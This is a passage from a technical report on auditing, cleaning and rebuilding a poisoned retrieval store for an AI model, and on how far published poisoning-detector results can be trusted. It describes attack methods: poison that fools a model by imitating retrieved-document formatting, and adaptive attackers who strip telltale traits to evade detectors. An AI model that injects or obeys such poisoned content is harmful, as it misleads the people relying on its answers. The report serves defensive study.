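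*Utility Under Attack* also cites Louck's proof that no defence that relies only on an entry's content or derivation history can be sound against laundering. Louck's remedy is to record the text's origin permanently when it first enters the system, so that later summaries and copies can't gain a more trusted one. That works for text that software copies, but an employee who retypes the figure leaves no link to the original. The engineer can use the retrieval log to see who received answers based on the 60 entries, then check what those people wrote afterwards. If they have added 900 entries since, reading them all would take 30 hours, though searching them for the false claims would be quicker.

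Even imperfect records of origin can help considerably. *memorywire* reports that the field recording an entry's source was the most useful aid in its tests of recovery from poisoning.

### Checking new entries before they can do harm

An operator can also keep unchecked entries out of the search results. The simplest rule is to check every new entry before making it retrievable. The delay can be a problem for a store that follows news or market prices.

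Xu and colleagues designed a compromise. A new entry becomes retrievable immediately, but only until a deadline. If the entry has not passed its checks by then, a separate program hides it, and it returns only if it passes later. The program doesn't wait for the checks, so a long queue can't extend the exposure. For every unchecked entry,

time visible ≤ deadline + time needed to hide it

The second term can be noticeable. In one test of a common vector database, hiding an entry through the search index took about 0.43 seconds or less in 95% of cases.

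The researchers tested this on their store of newsgroup posts while the checking program had a backlog. In the main comparison, every check gave the right result, so the table shows the effect of timing alone.

| Rule for new entries | Poisoned retrievals (median) |
|---|---|
| Make retrievable at once, never check | 49 |
| Make retrievable at once, check later, no deadline | 34 |
| Make retrievable at once, hide after one second if unchecked | 7 |
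| Check first | 0 |

With the deadline, legitimate entries became retrievable within 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.3 seconds under the check-first rule. But during the backlog, all six legitimate entries in each run reached the deadline unchecked and disappeared. Most returned, typically after about five seconds. A two-second deadline doubled the number of poisoned retrievals to 14.

The quality of the checks matters more than these seconds. When the researchers used a real detector's decisions on 300 new entries, it approved 38 poisoned ones and refused 29 legitimate ones. All 38 poisoned entries remained retrievable until the end of the test, even under the check-first rule.

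A store of company policies has little need for the deadline. Nobody is harmed if a new payment policy takes a day to appear, so the operator can make it wait for the finance director's approval. The software described in *memorywire* shows a reviewer how a proposed entry would change the current store, and keeps the entry out of search results until the reviewer accepts it.

Reviewing everything would take too much time, so the operator has to choose what to review. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint proposes holding any new item that conflicts with an existing one until a user confirms it, and giving extra weight to anything about payments or bank details. The forged limit would meet both criteria.

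### Going back to an earlier copy

A snapshot is a saved copy of the store at one moment, and a rollback replaces the current store with that copy. Suppose the engineer finds the forged page on 20 September and has a snapshot from 1 March. Restoring the snapshot removes everything the attacker has planted since then, including entries nobody has found.

Rolling the store back to an earlier snapshot removes any poisoned entries added since then, along with everything else that employees have added. If they have added 9,000 entries since a 1 March snapshot and deleted 700, a rollback loses the 9,000 and brings back the 700, which may include outdated policies and personal data that the company was legally required to erase.

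Lin and colleagues distinguish restoring an old state from a repair that keeps later valid work. The engineer could restore the March snapshot and use the log to repeat every later change except those made by the compromised account. This is fairly simple for uploaded documents, because one upload rarely depends on another, but it is harder for an assistant that writes new memories from old ones. Lin and colleagues describe one method that repeats the assistant's work from a clean starting point, but it requires the software to behave the same way each time. Rollback can't recover the €20,000, so the company has to deal with the payment separately.

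A rollback requires a date before which the store was clean, and finding a poisoned entry doesn't establish that date. If the attacker planted another page in January, restoring the March snapshot restores that page too, and people may trust it more because it comes from a backup. Snapshots also expire. If a company keeps them for 90 days, its oldest would date from late June, and every copy would contain the forged page.

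Even if the engineer never restores an old snapshot, comparing it with the current store shows every entry added, changed or deleted since, including changes missing from the log. Reading 9,000 new entries would take about 300 hours, far less than reading the whole store. The comparison works only if the attacker couldn't alter the snapshot.

Some systems keep old versions of individual facts. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes one called Zep, which records where each fact came from, when it became true and when it stopped being true. An update marks the old fact as expired instead of deleting it. If an update changed a payment limit, for example, an auditor could see both the old and new figures without restoring anything.

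### Quarantine or deletion

An entry in quarantine stays on file, but the system can't retrieve it. If 5 of 60 suspicious entries are forged, deleting all 60 would destroy 55 legitimate ones. The engineer can instead quarantine all 60 on the first day and release the legitimate ones as people confirm them. Quarantine also preserves the forged text, which the engineer may need later to search for copies.

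*MemSecBench* found that cleanup often destroys legitimate content. In one test, Xu and colleagues compared removing entries by source, by batch and individually. All three methods removed all the poison, but collateral removal was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero for individual entries. However, removing entries individually requires knowing which ones are poisoned, which is what the audit is meant to determine.

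Quarantine can also cause wrong answers. If the engineer hides both payment pages, the assistant may rely on the rule about the director's signature, which applies only above €50,000, and again tell the clerk that no approval is needed. The engineer could prevent this by adding a temporary entry with a notice that the payment limit is under review and the name of someone to ask.

### A false document inside a real entry

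Quarantine and deletion work on whole entries. False RAG Entry Injection, the MITRE technique mentioned earlier, exploits this. The attacker gets an ordinary-looking text, such as an email, into the store. Part of the text is formatted like the search results the system gives the language model. When the system retrieves the email, the model mistakes that part for a separate document.

The store contains one entry, an email, but the model appears to receive two documents, the email and, for example, a payment policy. The attacker may also be able to make up the policy's title, author and date. If the policy names the finance director as its author, an auditor who searches the database for the director's recent pages won't find it, because the database has a record of only the email. The false policy has no identifier of its own, so the auditor can't delete it separately from the email. MITRE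 adds that the technique gets around tools that monitor the data.

The operator has to remove the whole email or edit it. Editing is better if the email also contains something the company needs, such as a delivery date. After editing, the operator saves the corrected text as a new version, recomputes its embedding, and corrects the email in the original mailbox so that the false part doesn't return.

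Records of origin are particularly useful here if the software reads them from the database, not the text. The real record shows that the entry is an email from outside the company, whatever the text says about the finance director. An auditor can also search all entries for text that imitates the system's own format for search results. Genuine emails and policies rarely contain such text.

### Checking that the answer has changed

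A deletion may not take effect immediately. When RoyChowdhury and colleagues deleted a false sales report, Copilot kept using it until it next indexed the files. It still cited the report, but the link was dead, so the reader could no longer inspect the source.

Many vector databases only mark an entry as deleted. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 entries from a ChromaDB database. Ordinary queries no longer returned them, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the files on disk. This is a serious problem for private data. A poisoned entry can't affect an answer while queries skip it, but it may return if someone rebuilds the index from those files. One widely used type of index in the FAISS search library has no delete function, so the operator has to rebuild the index or filter the results.

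The basic check on a deletion is to wait a few seconds and search again. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, did this 270 times across five systems, and the deleted entry never appeared among the first 40 results. They also argue that deleted entries continue to influence searches, because the results shifted more when they deleted the top result than when they deleted a similar entry outside the top five. But deleting the top result changes the results even if the deletion is perfect, while deleting an entry that wasn't among them usually doesn't. The shift also remained after they rebuilt the index, which suggests that the missing entry caused most of it.

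For the payment limit, the engineer should empty the answer cache, ask the clerk's question in several wordings, and check the retrieved entries as well as the answers. The assistant may say "approval needed" because it tends to give cautious answers, even if the forged page is still among its results. The forged page and its copies should be gone from the results, and the genuine page should be present. Leaving the forged page out of a single prompt would be a weaker test because it doesn't show which entries would be retrieved in its place.

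*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that any claim of recovery specify which derived items have been repaired and tested, which remain out of reach, and what is still uncertain. An incident report might say that the engineer deleted the page and two copies and tested eleven questions, but couldn't check files that employees had saved on their laptops. Such a report is more useful to the next auditor than a note that the problem is solved.

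### When to rebuild from trusted sources

The operator can also discard the store and build a new one from sources that the attacker couldn't change. Whether this is better than an audit depends mostly on how far the records narrow the search. If the engineer can justify reading only 60 entries, a rebuild would waste effort. If the log has gaps or nobody knows when the attack began, an audit would take 3,333 hours of reading, and the reader might still miss some forgeries.

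Suppose 90,000 of the company's 100,000 entries come from documents whose originals are in the finance handbook, the contract archive and the personnel system, which the attacker cannot reach. Software can import those entries again from the originals without anyone judging whether they are true. The other 10,000 entries exist only in the store and would take 333 hours to read. They could stay in quarantine until someone reads them, starting with the most frequently used. In this example, a rebuild cuts the reading by 90% and also removes forgeries that a reader would have missed.

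Rebuilding is also the better choice when poison is widespread. *MemAudit* (2026) tested a method that looks for memories that strongly affect harmful answers and have an unusual position among the others. It stopped the attack completely when 10% or 15% of the memories were poisoned, but broke down at 24% and above. At those levels, the false memories supported one another, so removing one changed little, and they no longer looked unusual. The study suggests a rollback or a general clean-up in such cases. An attacker is unlikely to poison 24% of a large store but could poison that share of a small folder.

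Rebuilding the store does not remove poisoned content that is already in its sources. If the attacker edited the finance handbook, the new store will contain the €50,000 limit again. An operator whose store consists of crawled web pages may have no trusted originals to use. Honest errors in the originals also come back, and corrections that employees made only in the store are lost. The operator also has to close the attacker's way in before rebuilding, or the new store will soon be poisoned too.

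The old store is worth keeping in quarantine after a rebuild, because auditors can compare it with the new one to see what the attacker changed. The forged payment page would differ from the one in the handbook. Auditors would next investigate any other entry that should match an original but doesn't.

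## How far reported detection rates can be trusted

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers calculated miss rates from poison they had planted themselves. Texts made by one attack program tend to share traits unrelated to being false, such as their length or a repeated phrase. A detector can score very well by recognising those traits, but it could still miss an insider's change from €5,000 to €50,000 in a genuine policy page, which would have none of them.

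### The question inside the poison

Many tests of defences use PoisonedRAG, whose published code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. This helps the system retrieve the passage. Legitimate passages rarely contain a user's exact question. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, built a detector that does little more than search each retrieved passage for the question. On PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions, it caught all the poison and flagged only 2.5% of legitimate passages.

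They also checked how 21 published evaluations of defences had made their poison:

- Eight used poison that contained the target question word for word. These include the evaluations of TrustRAG, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin.
- Five used poison that repeated a fragment several times or had an unusual length. In one of them, the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and the legitimate ones exactly 100, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999.
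- Two, the evaluations of GMTP and ZKIP, used neither.
- Six did not publish enough detail to tell.

Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the setting a user would deploy, which makes their results hard to judge.

A defence tested on poison that copies the question may still be good, but the reader can't tell how much of its success comes from the copying. This applies to RAGOrigin's miss rate of less than 1%, because one of the method's three scores measures how well an entry predicts the words of the question.

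### What happens without the question

Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. In their store of 24,295 Wikipedia entries, the system still retrieved 93% of the passages for their target questions, down from 99%.

The change lowered AUROC most for RAGuard, a filter by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (not the RAGuard that includes ZKIP), from 0.953 to 0.758. RAGuard looks for passages that are unusually similar to the question or whose two halves differ in fluency. Pasting a question onto the front of a passage probably affects both measures.

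| Detector | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | False-positive rate, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| Classifier by Kumar and Sahaym | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Contradiction filter | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8%, 38.8% |
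| Perplexity cut-off | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |

TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because they look for groups of similar passages among the search results. These figures come from re-implementations, which may contain mistakes, so the researchers also ran the code TrustRAG's developers published. It removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages with the question and 98.0% without it, along with 12.2% of the clean passages in both cases.

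However, TrustRAG's first stage benefits from another trait of the attack, which plants five similar passages for each question. It wouldn't have that advantage against a single forged policy page. The filter can also block an attack by removing every passage. When it was given only the five highest-ranked passages, most of which were poisoned, it removed all five for 84 of 100 questions. This prevents the assistant from repeating the attacker's answer from the store, but also from looking up the payment limit there.

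The contradiction filter did worse than guessing, since it flagged legitimate passages far more often than poisoned ones. It keeps the largest group of passages that don't contradict each other, and five planted passages that give the same false answer can easily form that group. On a store of medical abstracts, it flagged none of the poisoned passages.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

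A high AUROC doesn't show whether the detector's threshold lies between the scores of the poisoned and legitimate entries. Suppose a detector has learned that poisoned entries are short, and it flags every entry that scores above 0.5. An attacker then writes longer ones. In this invented example, the four legitimate entries score 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 whether the poisoned entries are short or long.

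| Poisoned entries | Their scores | AUROC | Miss rate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Longer | 0.45, 0.42, 0.38 | 0.92 | 100% |

With the longer entries, 11 of the 12 pairs are still in the right order, and a threshold of 0.35 would catch all three with one false alarm. But an operator without labelled examples has no reason to lower the threshold, because a detector that flags nothing gives the same result whether or not the store is poisoned.

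Kumar and Sahaym's own classifier failed in this way on the medical abstracts. The planted passages had about 42 words, fewer than nearly all the abstracts, and the classifier had learned to treat short texts as poison. When the researchers padded the passages to a normal length with ordinary words in random order, the AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.953, but the miss rate at the chosen threshold rose from zero to 98.6%. With a threshold set for 5% false positives, the miss rate would have been 32.1%. The miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage, which has fixed thresholds, rose from zero to 82.7%.

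The classifier's design was partly to blame, since a different type of model trained on the same measurements still caught every padded passage. When the researchers removed both the copied question and the difference in length, that model failed too, with an AUROC of 0.57. No threshold can rescue a ranking that is close to random. (The system retrieved only 18% of those passages for their target questions, so the attacker also lost most of them.)

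An auditor can work without a threshold by reading entries from most to least suspicious until time runs out. The AUROC is a poor guide for this as well, because it gives equal weight to every pair of poisoned and legitimate entries. If a store holds 100,000 legitimate entries and every poisoned one ranks just below 4,700 of them, the AUROC is 0.953, but an auditor with time to read 500 entries would find none of the poisoned ones.

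### The case that the study leaves out

The study is small. Its four stores hold between 21,000 and 34,000 entries, and every test used 40 questions and the same embedding model. Kumar and Sahaym generated the poison for three of the stores themselves, following published attacks. They also re-implemented most of the defences, and they report that an error in an earlier version made one defence block most legitimate documents.

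One suggestion is to describe any set of test poison by two numbers: the share of entries that contain the target question, and the share whose length is within the store's normal range. These numbers matched the broad pattern across the four stores but pointed in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of store, attack and defence. They are a useful warning sign, but they cannot be used to correct a published miss rate.

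The study excludes fluent falsehoods with legitimate provenance, which is its most serious gap for an audit. The forged payment policy, uploaded from a finance employee's account, is one of these, and it is the case an auditor has most reason to fear. The study also didn't test whether a detector can tell poison from a genuine correction. Its miss rates therefore don't apply to the forged policy. However, several detectors missed more poison as it lost its telltale traits, and the forged policy has hardly any.

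Evidence from a somewhat closer case supports the same conclusion. Kumar and colleagues had a language model rewrite genuine passages into false ones, then trained a text classifier to tell the two apart. On Natural Questions, the classifier caught about 23% of the false passages, and its reported accuracy implies that it flagged about 4% of the genuine ones. Its AUROC was about 0.69.

### One defence, two attackers

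Mohanty and colleagues tested TriShieldRAG, their own defence, against both the standard PoisonedRAG attack and an attacker who knew how the defence worked. TriShieldRAG checks each document separately, scores the retrieved documents for trust, and has three language models vote on the answer. On a Wikipedia store of 2.68 million entries, it cut the standard attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

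The adaptive attacker left out the target question and gave the documents ordinary titles, but didn't change the text that made the false claim. All 500 planted documents passed the first check, and the attack success rate was 62% with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the rate was 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

Mohanty and colleagues recorded the decision of each stage, so they could see why. The first check gave every standard planted document a score of exactly 0.5, which was also the threshold, entirely because the document contained the question. This one sign accounted for nearly the whole fall from 79% to 1%, and the other two stages were hardly needed. When poison did reach them, the trust score often ranked it above the genuine documents. This happened even though the researchers had lowered the planted documents' trust scores by marking them as poisoned in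 their source labels, an advantage no operator would have.

When the attacker left out the question, the success rate on Natural Questions without a defence fell from 79% to 56%. A search for copied questions is therefore worth keeping, because it takes almost no effort and pushes attackers towards a weaker attack. But the 1% figure applies only to attackers who don't know about the search.

### Other conditions that change the result

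Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested seven defences against 13 attacks. Perplexity and embedding-norm filters made almost no difference on Natural Questions. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62% of targets without a defence, 60% with the perplexity filter and 61% with the norm filter. The researchers think the texts in a large store are too varied for any single threshold to work reliably.

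TrustRAG reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but under attack the system with TrustRAG answered fewer questions correctly than an undefended system with a clean store (68% compared with 82%). On HotpotQA, the figures were 60% and 92%. The logs showed that TrustRAG often removed every retrieved text even when all of them were legitimate.

The benchmark also includes stores with extra correct texts. Adding five per question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, and adding 30 cut it to 3%. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of repetition, because a language model wrote the extra texts for the target questions and each one began with the question. TrustRAG's loss of accuracy was particularly clear in the expanded stores, perhaps because a group of similar correct texts looks much like a group of planted ones.

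Detection rates can depend heavily on how many entries the attacker plants. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores, with its threshold set for 1% false positives. It stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim when the attacker planted one passage per question, but none when the attacker planted five. This may be because one planted passage stands out from the four beside it, while five leave little to compare them with. TrustRAG's first stage looks for groups, so it would be expected to do worse against one planted passage than against several.

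A crude rule for counting successful attacks can also make a defence look worse than it is. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, 60 of 100 answers contained the attacker's claim with or without TrustRAG, which removed the claim from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. Many of those answers mentioned the claim only to question or reject it. When Dahal and Xiong had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the claim, the count was 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it.

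### The same detector with less poison

Precision is the share of flagged entries that really are poisoned. It depends on how common poison is as well as on the detector. If π is the share of entries that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned entries that the detector flags, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Giri and colleagues tested their detector on a far higher share of poisoned documents than most operators would face. They poisoned 30% of the documents, which gave them 15 poisoned cases and 85 clean ones per run. With a mixture of attacks, the detector caught 6 of the 15 and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. Its accuracy was 91%, compared with 85% for a detector that called every case clean.

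Zero false alarms in 85 clean cases is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3.5%. Suppose the true rate is 1% and recall is 40%, as it was in that test.

| Poison in the store | Share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the test by Giri and colleagues | 30% | 94% |
| Wikipedia store used by Kumar and Sahaym | about 2% | 45% |
| 500 entries among 2.68 million | 0.019% | 0.7% |
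| 5 entries among 2.68 million | 0.0002% | 0.007% |

The roughly 27,000 flagged entries would include 200 poisoned ones in the third row and only two in the fourth. Nobody knows what share of a store real attacks typically poison, but an attacker who wants to change one payment rule has no reason to forge 30% of the entries.

In the third row, for half of the flagged entries to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0075%, or one legitimate entry in 13,400. To show with 95% confidence that a detector has a rate that low, researchers would have to run it on about 40,000 legitimate entries and get no false positives.

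The detector's false-positive rate also changed with the model that wrote the answers. Giri and colleagues used Llama 3.3 in the main test. With Qwen 3.5, which gave wordier and more cautious answers, the detector raised 21 to 23 false alarms in 85 clean cases. At that rate, it would raise more than 660,000 false alarms on 2.68 million entries. The AUROC with Qwen was still 0.73, so part of the problem was that the threshold suited Llama and not Qwen.

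### What a fair test of an audit would report

Most of these evaluations covered only the passages retrieved for questions the attacker had targeted. An auditor doesn't know those questions and has to check the whole store. A fair test would therefore plant a few poisoned entries in a complete store similar to the operator's and withhold the targeted questions from the detector.

The planted entries should include the kinds an operator fears: changed figures, forged updates, old policies with new dates, and entries that mislead by leaving something out. The researchers should report the detection rate for each kind separately, because an average would hide the fact that a detector catches every hidden instruction but misses every changed figure.

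Researchers also need legitimate edits made in the same way as the poisoned ones. If a language model rewrites 50 policy pages and falsifies one figure in each, it should rewrite another 50 without changing any facts. The researchers should add some genuine policy changes too. A detector that flags all of these pages is responding to rewriting or change, and can't help the auditor tell a forgery from an ordinary revision. They should also compare the detector with counting words and searching for copied questions, because a complicated detector that can't beat these methods has not been shown to do anything more.

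Researchers testing a detector should set its threshold in advance, using only information that an operator would have. After the first round, they should let an attacker who knows the method rewrite the planted entries. Kumar and Sahaym point out that a rewritten entry that passes the detector counts as a successful evasion only if the system still retrieves it and it still makes the false claim.

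Suppose researchers plant 50 independently written forgeries in a copy of a company store with 100,000 entries. With invented results, their report might include these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Forgeries found | 30 of 50 (95% confidence interval: 46–72%) |
| Legitimate entries flagged | 500 of 100,000 (0.5%) |
| Precision | 5.7% |
| Time to read the flagged entries, at two minutes each | 18 hours |
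| Forgeries expected in a random sample of the same size | 0.3 |
| Forgeries found after the attacker adapts | 8 of 50 |

This detector would be far more useful than the one in the test by Giri and colleagues, even though its precision is 5.7% and theirs was 100%. Someone reading its 530 flagged entries would find about 100 times as many forgeries as someone reading 530 entries at random. The confidence interval is wide because 50 forgeries is a small sample. Planting five versions of each would not narrow it much, because a detector that catches one version will often catch the other four.

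The test should also measure how the audit affects the system's answers. The researchers could ask the same questions of the clean and the poisoned store, with and without the audit, as Dahal and Xiong did for defences that act when a question arrives. This would show which correct answers the system lost because the audit removed a legitimate entry.

The researchers would know which entries they had planted, but they couldn't be sure that the other 100,000 were clean. Some of the 500 apparent false alarms might be entries that really are wrong, because of an honest mistake or a real attack. An expert should check at least a sample of them against signed policies, both to correct the false-positive rate and because the operator would want to know about any bad entries.
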